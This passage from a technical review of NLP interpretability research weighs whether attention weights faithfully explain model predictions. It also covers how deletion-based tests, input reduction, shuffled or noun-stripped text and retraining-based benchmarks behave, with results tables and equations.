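Wiegreffe and Pinter then built the kind of adversary that they thought Jain and Wallace should have used, a complete model with its own attention layer. Let $b$ be the original model and $a$ the adversary. For each text, training minimises

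$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \log\frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

The first term keeps the adversary's output close to the original output. The sum, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is large when the adversary puts weight on tokens to which the original gave little, and the minus sign means that training favors this. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the heatmaps differ, relative to matching the predictions. The same parameters have to work for every text.

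The table gives results for selected values of $\lambda$. The last column is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (at most 0.693) between the two models' heatmaps.

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Adversary's F1 | Change in output (TVD) | Divergence of heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
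| Anaemia | 0.005 | 0.875 | 0.079 | 0.692 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| SST | 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.047 | 0.653 |

A model's heatmap can differ from the original's up to a point without reducing performance. The IMDB adversary with a divergence of 0.615 classifies reviews as well as the original. When the heatmaps barely overlap, most of the benefit of attention disappears. F1 falls below the uniform-weight score in both hospital datasets and more than halfway towards that score on IMDB. So the learned weights in these tasks are not arbitrary, although many other weightings work equally well.

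Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace's per-text search considerably exaggerated how easy it is. For example, in a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", that search moved all the weight to a single arbitrary token, whereas the trained adversary still had several tokens with weights above 0.1. Attention was hardest to manipulate on summaries of patients with diabetes, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

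According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) also found that attention can be trained to look unrelated to the information a model uses.

### Do the weights point to useful words?

The remaining test measures whether attention weights from one model help another. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights from outside the model, which they call guide weights. If the recurrent model's attention picks out informative words, its weights should help the simpler model.

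| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

These figures are F1 scores. The recurrent model's weights beat uniform weights on every dataset, and also beat the weights learned by the word-level model. On IMDB, the model guided by the recurrent model's weights did about as well as the recurrent model itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these weights capture a measure of token importance that does not depend on one particular model, and that the adversary's weights are not an equally good alternative.

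Anaemia is the exception, where the adversary's weights scored 0.932. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive examples and to a few telltale tokens that make the original weights hard to replace. The adversary's heatmaps were also closer to the originals on this dataset than on the others.

A word can be useful for the task even if the recurrent model didn't use it. The guide weights could also pass on the answer, because the recurrent model processes the whole review before assigning them. If it has classified a mixed review as positive, it could put a large weight on "great" and almost none on "bad". The word-level model would then get the right answer largely because the recurrent model already had it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results don't rule this out.

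The IMDB adversary reached an F1 of 0.905 with its own encoder, but its weights gave the word-level model an F1 of only 0.700, well below the result with uniform weights. This is probably because the adversary's encoder had carried evidence to positions where the words themselves are uninformative. The adversary is therefore an accurate, fully trained attention model whose heatmap highlights the wrong words, and a reader could not tell this from its accuracy. The guide test can identify such a heatmap as unhelpful, but a heatmap that passes may still misrepresent what its own model used.

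Attention does better when the test examines the encoder's vectors instead of the words. For *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) grouped the vectors with the highest weight in each text, then those with the second highest, and so on. They estimated each group's mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the common tanh attention, higher-ranked groups tended to contain more information about the output, even when Wen and colleagues trained the weights adversarially. When weights were nearly equal, their order was unreliable.

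Serrano and Smith had been more pessimistic about the same vectors, but their result is compatible with that of Wen and colleagues, who average over a whole dataset. Attention can do well on that average and still misrank the vectors in many individual texts. A vector can also contain a lot of information about the output without the output depending on it, particularly when the encoder has copied that information into several vectors. Wen and colleagues say that Wiegreffe and Pinter weakened the claim that attention is not explanation but did not establish that attention is explanation.

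### What each test assumes

Part of the disagreement comes from unstated views about what faithfulness requires. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests in the literature.

| Assumption | What it claims | Where it appears in this debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumption | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning | Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary |
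| Prediction assumption | A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Jain and Wallace's alternative heatmaps for one text |
| Linearity assumption | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Serrano and Smith's erasure tests |

The assumption that models with matching predictions use the same reasoning is doubtful. Suppose many negative reviews contain both "waste" and "dull". One classifier might rely on "waste" and another on "dull", and they could still agree on every review. Their heatmaps would differ, but each could be faithful to its own model. A trained adversary is also a different model from the original, so its different heatmap is evidence against attention as an explanation only if the assumption holds.

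This leaves both sides' arguments incomplete. Jain and Wallace kept the original encoder and output layer but used weights that the attention layer had not produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained weights from a real attention layer, but only by training a different model. A trained classifier gives each text one set of weights, so no experiment of this kind can make the same model produce two heatmaps for the same text.

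Jacovi and Goldberg add that all three assumptions are better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because one counterexample is enough to show that a method is unfaithful, while showing that it is faithful would require checking a very large number of inputs. Partly for this reason, they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, and they suggest doing so for particular regions of the input as well as for particular models and tasks. In the diabetes experiment, summaries for patients with and without the disease could be two such regions, since the results differed between them.

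By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute, since both had argued mainly from experiments.

### Are saliency methods a better choice?

Bastings and Filippova question why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. They observe that the goal in most of this literature is to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. For that purpose they recommend input saliency methods, which are designed specifically to score the importance of each input. These include gradient methods, methods that pass the output's score backwards through the network layer by layer, and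 methods that erase one word at a time.

Their main argument is that saliency methods cover more of the model than attention weights do. Saliency methods typically follow the computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes a single point along the way, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Attention isn't much more convenient either, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when the gradients could be used as the explanation.

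They also separate sensitivity from saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a word's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates saliency, which is how much the word contributed to the output. In a linear score $5x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the score is more sensitive to $x_1$, but $x_2$ contributes more (3, compared with 0.5 for $x_1$).

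Bastings and Filippova do not recommend a particular saliency method, but the choice can matter a great deal. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion test on IMDB, integrated gradients did much better than leave-one-out importance, which is also a saliency method. Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge that some of these methods are unreliable and that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

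They allow that attention can be useful for other purposes. They consider it legitimate to study what attention does inside a model for its own sake, and they cite work by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with heatmaps from attention trained on human explanations. Bibal and colleagues defend continued work on attention because models already learn attention weights to improve their performance, so it would be convenient if the same weights could also explain predictions without an additional tool.

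Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace eventually collaborated on *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which builds faithfulness into the model. Their system uses thresholded attention scores to select part of the text as the explanation, then classifies that part. Because the classifier receives only the selected words, its prediction cannot depend on any others.

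## What do models do with the ungrammatical text that deletion leaves behind?

Deleting a token leaves the model with a text that nobody wrote. The table shows what happens to the sentence "Anna did not find the film dull, although her brother hated it" as four words are deleted one at a time.

| Deleted so far | Remaining text | New damage |
|---|---|---|
| film | Anna did not find the dull, although her brother hated it | "The" has no noun, and "it" has nothing to refer to |
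| film, not | Anna did find the dull, although her brother hated it | The negation is gone |
| film, not, Anna | did find the dull, although her brother hated it | The first verb has no subject, and "her" refers to nobody |
| film, not, Anna, hated | did find the dull, although her brother it | The second clause has no verb |

Each deletion also damages the remaining words. "It" survives all four steps, but after the first, a reader can't tell what it means. Deleting only "not" from the full sentence instead leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, so a sentiment classifier that changes its answer is working properly. The last fragment in the table has no right answer, but the classifier still has to choose a class. Because the classifier was trained only on whole sentences, such a fragment is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind it did not see in training. Attention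 zeroing doesn't have this problem because it leaves the text whole.

### Deleting the least important words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied how far deletion can go before a model changes its answer. Most deletion tests start with the words at the top of a ranking. Their procedure, input reduction, starts at the bottom:

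1. Score each word by the fall in the probability $f(y \mid x)$ of the predicted answer $y$ when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the remaining words. If the answer is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, restore the word and stop.

The score is a form of leave-one-out importance, recalculated after every deletion. To save time, Feng and colleagues approximated it with the dot product of each word's embedding and the gradient. They say this approximation selected the same words as the exact calculation.

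The experiments used three tasks with two inputs each and shortened only one of the two. They shortened the question in SQuAD, where the model answers by picking out a stretch of a paragraph, and in VQA, where it answers a question about an image. In SNLI, they shortened the second sentence, the hypothesis. The models all used recurrent encoders. Searching several deletion paths at once helped find the shortest fragments, which averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

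In one SQuAD example, the paragraph says that Tesla used John Jacob Astor IV's investment in a lighting system to fund his Colorado Springs experiments instead. Deletion reduces the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still picks out the Colorado Springs experiments, and its confidence (the probability of its answer) rises from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and deletion reduces the hypothesis to "dancing". The model keeps its original answer, contradiction, with less confidence, although the premise, if anything, entails that one word.

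Confidence fell slightly overall on SQuAD and SNLI, and rose on VQA. This is partly due to the method, which at every step deletes the word whose removal leaves the answer's probability highest. It is in effect a search for fragments on which the model stays confident. Feng and colleagues showed that such fragments are easy to find, not that models stay confident after any deletion.

### The Broncos question

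In another SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers prepared for the Super Bowl at a San Jose State facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model predicts the first and last words of its answer separately, so each line of the table has two confidence values.

| Question | First word | Last word | Next deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
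| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the (first) |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

The first word deleted is "Broncos", the only word in the question that distinguishes the two teams. From the second line on, a person can't know whether the answer should be Stanford or San Jose State, but the model still answers Stanford University. The next four deletions remove "the", "for", "Bowl" and the other "the", and none of them changes either value by more than 0.02. Deleting "Where" lowers the values to 0.40 and 0.50, although the answer remains the same. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout, which is true of every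 line but the last.

Leave-one-out importance would not highlight "Broncos" in the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the model gave the word little importance. That is reasonable, but the deletion shows only that the model could give the same answer without "Broncos". It may have used the word when it was present and relied on "Where" and "practice" once it was removed. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a better check. If the answer changed to San Jose State, the word had been affecting the prediction.

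### Can people answer the fragments?

Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, then gave the originals to one group of crowdworkers and the fragments to another. The model's accuracy is 100% on both sets because input reduction never changes its answer. In a second experiment, workers saw the original with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and chose between the shortened versions.

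| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The near-even split in the last column means the fragments looked almost random to people. They still carried some information, since people got 47% right on average across the three SNLI classes, compared with 33% for guessing.

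Deletion tests can mislead because a model may keep its answer when the remaining fragment gives a person no grounds for it. On the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues, where lower is better, the question "did" would get $0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13$, which is better than the complete question's score of zero by definition. A good sufficiency score therefore doesn't establish that the selected words are evidence for the answer. In SQuAD, the model still has the paragraph, which may be enough to suggest the answer whatever the question contains.

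### Overconfidence and shifting rankings

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability on whole sentences, but it doesn't reward low confidence on fragments. The researchers compare these fragments to "rubbish examples" in image recognition, such as pure noise that a network sometimes labels with confidence. Overfitting late in training isn't enough to explain the results, because input reduction produced similar fragments with copies of the SQuAD model saved after each earlier pass through the training data.

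Their other explanation is that the importance ranking of the words shifts after each deletion, even when the prediction hardly changes. One SQuAD question asks what company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest. After "contest" is deleted, "advertisement" ranks highest by leave-one-out importance. After "QuickBooks" is deleted too, "advertisement" ranks lowest and is deleted next.

The definition of $g$ shows how this can happen. Deleting word $i$ changes the importance of word $j$ by

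$$g(x_j \mid x) - g(x_j \mid x_{-i}) = \big[f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})\big] - \big[f(y \mid x_{-j}) - f(y \mid x_{-i,-j})\big]$$

where $x_{-i,-j}$ is the text without either word. The first bracket is the effect of deleting $i$ from the full text, and the second is the effect of deleting $i$ when $j$ is already missing. Input reduction chooses $i$ to keep the first bracket small, but that puts no limit on the second.

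Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "awful" or "dreadful", and 0.3 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, each has an importance of zero, because deleting it alone doesn't change the probability. Once "awful" is deleted, the importance of "dreadful" rises to 0.6. If the classifier instead needs two words together, such as "not" and "worth", deleting one reduces the other's importance to zero.

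A test that ranks the words once on the full text and then deletes them in that order doesn't allow for this. In the review with both words, leave-one-out importance puts "awful" and "dreadful" at the bottom, although deleting both changes the decision. A similar effect may partly explain why leave-one-out did worse than integrated gradients when Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from IMDB reviews. Ranking again after every deletion would fix the problem, but deleting all of a 200-token review this way would take about 20,000 runs of the model, compared with 201 for a single ranking. Attention zeroing is less affected. With two classes and a linear output layer, each vector's contribution stays the same as others are removed, so a ranking by gradient times attention doesn't need to be recomputed.

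### Training the model to be uncertain

If overconfidence causes the strange fragments, training a model to be unsure about them should help. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the training set and then trained each model further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on normal inputs. In the second, $\tilde x$ is a reduced input and $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. $\lambda$ controls the balance between the two sums.

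| Task | Reduced length before | Reduced length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

After the repair, the Tesla question shrinks to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 on the SQuAD fragments rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Longer fragments are easier to answer anyway, so comparing them with random fragments of the same length is a fairer test. The share of workers who preferred the reduced question to the random fragment rose from 54% to 63% on SQuAD, but stayed at 62% on VQA and reached only an even split for SNLI entailment. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not lengthen the fragments, so the repair seems to depend on using the particular fragments on which the model was confident.

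Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, questioned the overconfidence explanation. They applied input reduction to BERT and XLNet, two extensively pretrained transformers. Earlier work had found that the probabilities of such models match their accuracy better than those of older models. SQuAD questions still shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet, and questions from five other datasets shrank to between 1.1 and 2.6. The most common SQuAD fragment, at 40%, was an empty question. In those cases the paragraph alone was enough to produce the answer, and the same may be true of many one-word fragments.

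The fragments also transferred between models. When a model was tested on fragments made with a model trained on a different dataset, its F1 was on average 47% of the way from its score on randomly shortened questions to its score on full ones. Feng and colleagues had found something similar on SNLI, where fragments made with one model produced the same prediction in a differently built model 81.3% of the time. Longpre and colleagues infer that the fragments may contain signals useful across datasets, even though people can't interpret them. When they trained models to be uncertain on fragments, F1 fell by 0.2 points on the models' own datasets and by 2.7 points on others, though the effect varied a lot between datasets.

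The transfer results are good evidence that the fragments aren't just quirks of one model. The argument about overconfidence is weaker, because a model can have sensible probabilities on complete questions and still be overconfident on one-word questions. BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the original in 85% of the SQuAD cases.

### Sorted, shuffled and half-deleted sentences

Input reduction selects its fragments, so it can't show how models respond to damaged text in general. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) used fixed rules to damage every text in several validation sets, then measured how often the prediction of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, stayed the same. The table shows results for three of their nine rules on three tasks. MNLI is an inference task like SNLI, QQP is a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and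 SST-2 is a two-class version of the SST film-review sentences.

| Change to the text | Examples that people judged meaningless | Same prediction, MNLI | Same prediction, QQP | Same prediction, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in alphabetical order | 94% | 79.1% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| Words in random order | 94% | 79.4% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Least important half deleted | 86% | 69.4% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
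| Expected from random answers | | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

One film review calls its subject "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise." Deletion reduced this to "a–n won do to franchise", and RoBERTa gave the negative class a probability of 99.96% for both versions. RoBERTa's average confidence was 95% on the damaged MNLI texts and 98% on the originals.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a damaged text has no correct label, so a reliable model should be unsure about it. This argument fits natural language inference, where crowdworkers who tried to reconstruct the damaged text chose the right label only 35% of the time, down from 77% on the originals. The argument seems too strict for sentiment analysis, because a shuffled sentence that contains "thrilling" is still evidence that the review is positive.

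Standard methods for correcting a model's confidence hardly helped. The best one halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on MNLI, but the share of unchanged predictions on reordered text fell only from 82% to 80%. Adding an "invalid" class and training on damaged examples worked much better. The resulting model recognised 97% of the invalid MNLI inputs, while its accuracy on normal ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Models can therefore learn to detect this kind of damage, but they don't learn to do so from ordinary training.

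In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in examples that BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT had classified correctly. On five two-class tasks, between 76% and 89% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), accuracy fell to 51%, so the models could use word order when the task required it.

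Pham and colleagues also used LIME to measure word importance before and after shuffling. On four tasks the average size of the scores changed by only about 0.008, which they take to mean that each word contributed much the same as before. This looks more stable than the shifting rankings under input reduction, but the two results are hard to compare because Pham and colleagues used only examples whose predictions stayed the same under five shuffles, and because an average can stay the same while the ranking of individual words changes.

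### Large language models without nouns

Large language models usually work from a prompt, without training on the particular task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from inference examples and gave the results to eight such models, with RoBERTa for comparison. They report how much of a model's performance above chance remains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

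Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance accuracy, which is one third for three labels. The table compares MNLI with ANLI, a harder dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

| Model | MNLI accuracy, full text | $R$ without nouns, MNLI | ANLI accuracy, full text | $R$ without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
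| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

All of these models except Grok 4.7 kept far more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI. Grok 4.7 is the only one that reasons before answering, and its figures come from just 400 examples per task.

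Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference to the datasets. MNLI hypotheses contain cues that remain without the nouns, such as "not" and "never", which often mark a contradiction. To rule out that the models remembered MNLI from pretraining, they built new examples, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight large models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not", the order reversed for all seven models they tested. The new set is small and most examples had a single annotator, but such a consistent reversal is hard to explain by memory.

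A model can also keep its answer because it learned that answer in training. On yes/no questions about biomedicine, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance after all the supporting evidence was removed.

Deletion also pushed the models towards a single label. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI examples, up from 52% on the full text. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its above-chance performance. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the damaged examples to remove any constant preference for one label, the figure rose to 49%. Such a preference affects any test that counts decision flips. If damaged text tends to produce "neutral", examples that started as "neutral" will rarely flip, and the others may flip early whichever words the test deletes.

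### Scrambled and nonsensical prompts

Word order matters little to large models in some settings. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answers to AIME 2025 mathematics problems from written-out reasoning. They scored 62% to 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but below 3% when those words were replaced with random ones. Extracting an answer from a finished solution is easier than working one out, so this doesn't prove that word order is unimportant for reasoning.

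Ungrammatical text can also change a model's internal representations considerably, so a model may give the same answer before and after a deletion but compute it rather differently. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how different models represent sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received the same intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but its effect grew towards the middle of the network.

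In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) replaced the words of a question with random ones of the same grammatical type, keeping only the name the question was about. "Where is Paris located?" became "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and the model still answered "France". This result was not typical. In their main experiment, three sizes of OLMo 2 scored 92% to 94% on normal prompts but only 13% to 24% on nonsensical ones.

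### How much of a prompt is dispensable?

The modern method closest to input reduction is a search for the shortest prompt that preserves a model's output. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies such a search to prompts that contain worked examples, and removes 65% of the characters on average without changing the content of the output. The averages were 79% and 86% for the two models with about 70 billion parameters, and 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. These prompts are repetitive, so much of what the search removes may really be unnecessary.

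Two papers test models on text compressed by deleting tokens in a single pass. *Telegraph English* (2026) tests the compressor LLMLingua-2. When it deleted half of the tokens, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 4.5 points on questions about main facts and by 11.8 points on questions about fine details. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) deletes the tokens that a small BERT model scores as least important, and reports that most models perform as well after a 20% cut.

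In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) gave eight models questions with more and more word classes missing, and accuracy fell as the deletions became stricter, down to single digits in the worst cases. The first level removes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words, the second keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the third keeps only nouns and numbers. At the third level, "Anna had 5 apples and gave away 2" becomes "Anna 5 apples 2", which no longer indicates whether to add or subtract. Some of the drop in accuracy came from a limit on answer length, which Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered at each level, from 400 tokens to 20 at the strictest.

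At the first level, GPT-5.4's answers grew by an average of 18 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 13, while GPT-4o's stayed the same length. A classifier can't respond to damaged text in a comparable way, because it outputs only class probabilities.

Deleting words can lower a model's accuracy even when the words carry little meaning. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), deleting function words and punctuation consistently did so, most of all when the model had to find small facts in a long text. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), deleting "the" had almost no effect on question answering, but deleting "a" made it worse. The paper's tentative explanation is that models store intermediate results at the positions of such words. If so, deleting an "a" can also remove information about other words, and the change in output would overstate the importance of the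 "a" itself.

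## Does the unnatural input undermine the case against attention?

Only some of the 2019 tests give the model damaged text. The table sorts them by what the encoder and the output layer receive.

| Test | Encoder's input | Output layer's input | Exposure to the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out importance | A text with a word missing | A weighted sum computed from the damaged text | Full |
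| Gradient importance | The original text | The original weighted sum | None |
| Attention permutation and adversarial weights | The original text | The original vectors in new proportions | Partial |
| Attention zeroing | The original text | The original vectors with some left out, or a vector of zeros once none remain | Partial |

### Could broken grammar explain the weak correlations?

Jain and Wallace warn that gradients and leave-one-out importance are not enough to explain a neural model, citing Feng and colleagues, who had shown that models stay confident on meaningless fragments. If removing a word disturbs a recurrent encoder unpredictably, leave-one-out importance is a noisy ranking, and attention could disagree with that ranking without being wrong.

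The best check on this is the gradients, which Jain and Wallace computed on complete sentences, so broken grammar cannot have affected them. Attention agreed only weakly with them too. In the preprint, attention's average correlation with gradients was at most 0.07 higher than its correlation with leave-one-out importance, except in one class of the tweets about drug reactions, where it was 0.16 higher. On some datasets the two correlations were equal, or the one with leave-one-out was slightly higher. Deletion therefore probably lowered the correlations only a little. Leave-one-out importance also agreed better with gradients than with attention on every dataset but SNLI, whereas it would have agreed poorly with both if deletion had turned it into noise.

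The correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance was lower on CNN articles than on most of the short texts, even though removing one word from an average CNN article, which has 761 tokens, does little damage. This is further evidence that unnatural input doesn't explain the low correlation.

Deleting words from the averaging encoder's input produced rankings that agreed well with attention, but this doesn't show that deletion is a fair test of the recurrent encoder. The averaging encoder ignores word order, so broken grammar cannot affect it. The recurrent encoder's weaker agreement could arise because it mixes words together or because it reacts badly to damaged sentences. Gradients help separate these explanations because they can be computed without damaging any sentences. They also agreed much better with attention under the averaging encoder, so mixing is enough to explain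 the difference.

### Familiar vectors in unfamiliar proportions

Permuting or zeroing attention weights leaves the text unchanged but can give the output layer a weighted sum unlike any it received in training. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) describe Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered attention weights this way in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Perhaps no change to the text would make the attention layer produce such weights.

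Rescaling makes the input less unnatural in one way, because it keeps the weighted sum from shrinking. Serrano and Smith also trained their hierarchical models with dropout in the classification layer, at rates from about 25% to 70%. Dropout sets random entries of a vector to zero during training, so that layer was trained on incomplete vectors.

Rescaling doesn't help when the remaining vectors originally had almost no attention weight. If their weights totaled 0.01, rescaling multiplies each one by 100, so vectors that supplied 1% of the original sum now supply all of it. Training put little pressure on the output layer to respond sensibly to these vectors, because the training signal that reaches a vector through the weighted sum is proportional to its attention weight. This matters most for decisions that flipped only after hundreds of removals. Rescaling is also impossible once no items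 are left, and the vector of zeros that Serrano and Smith then use is, as they say, arbitrary.

Could these strange sums explain why attention did worse than gradients in the removal test? Let $A$ be the total weight of the removed items. The distance between the original weights $\alpha$ and the rescaled weights $\alpha'$ is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[A + \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \Big(\frac{\alpha_i}{1-A} - \alpha_i\Big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}[A + A] = A$$

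Removing the items with the highest attention weights first maximizes $A$ for any number of removals, so the attention order moves the weights as far as possible from their original values at every step. If unfamiliar proportions caused the flips, the attention order should have flipped decisions soonest. In the models with an encoder, however, the gradient order flipped them sooner far more often than the attention order did. Unfamiliar sums could explain this only if they tended to preserve the original decision, which is possible for a class that the model predicts by default but unlikely across all the classes of four datasets.

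The gradient order also beat the attention order in Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion test. That test is more open to the objection about unnatural input, because they deleted large parts of each text, but it doesn't share the weakness of zeroing.

### Lost information or a strange input?

The general form of the objection comes from research on images. When a classifier does worse after part of its input is removed, it may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to an input unlike any in its training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information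 needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the first network could not use it.

One proposed test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, in both the training and test data, and then trains a new model. It compares this model's accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals.

To show why retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

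$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise, and the vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been removed first. When they retrained the model, its accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

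Hooker and colleagues take this as a failure of the test without retraining. But the best linear model for these data has weights proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{|d|^2 + 0.01}\, d$$

which are generally not zero for the other twelve features. Those features contain the noise $\eta$, and the model uses them to cancel the same noise in the first four. When they are gone, the noise is no longer cancelled and accuracy falls. The fall is therefore a correct report of what the original model depended on, although a retrained model can manage without those features. Retraining shows which inputs are needed to predict the label, which can differ from the inputs that one trained model used.

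### Inputs the model never learned to handle

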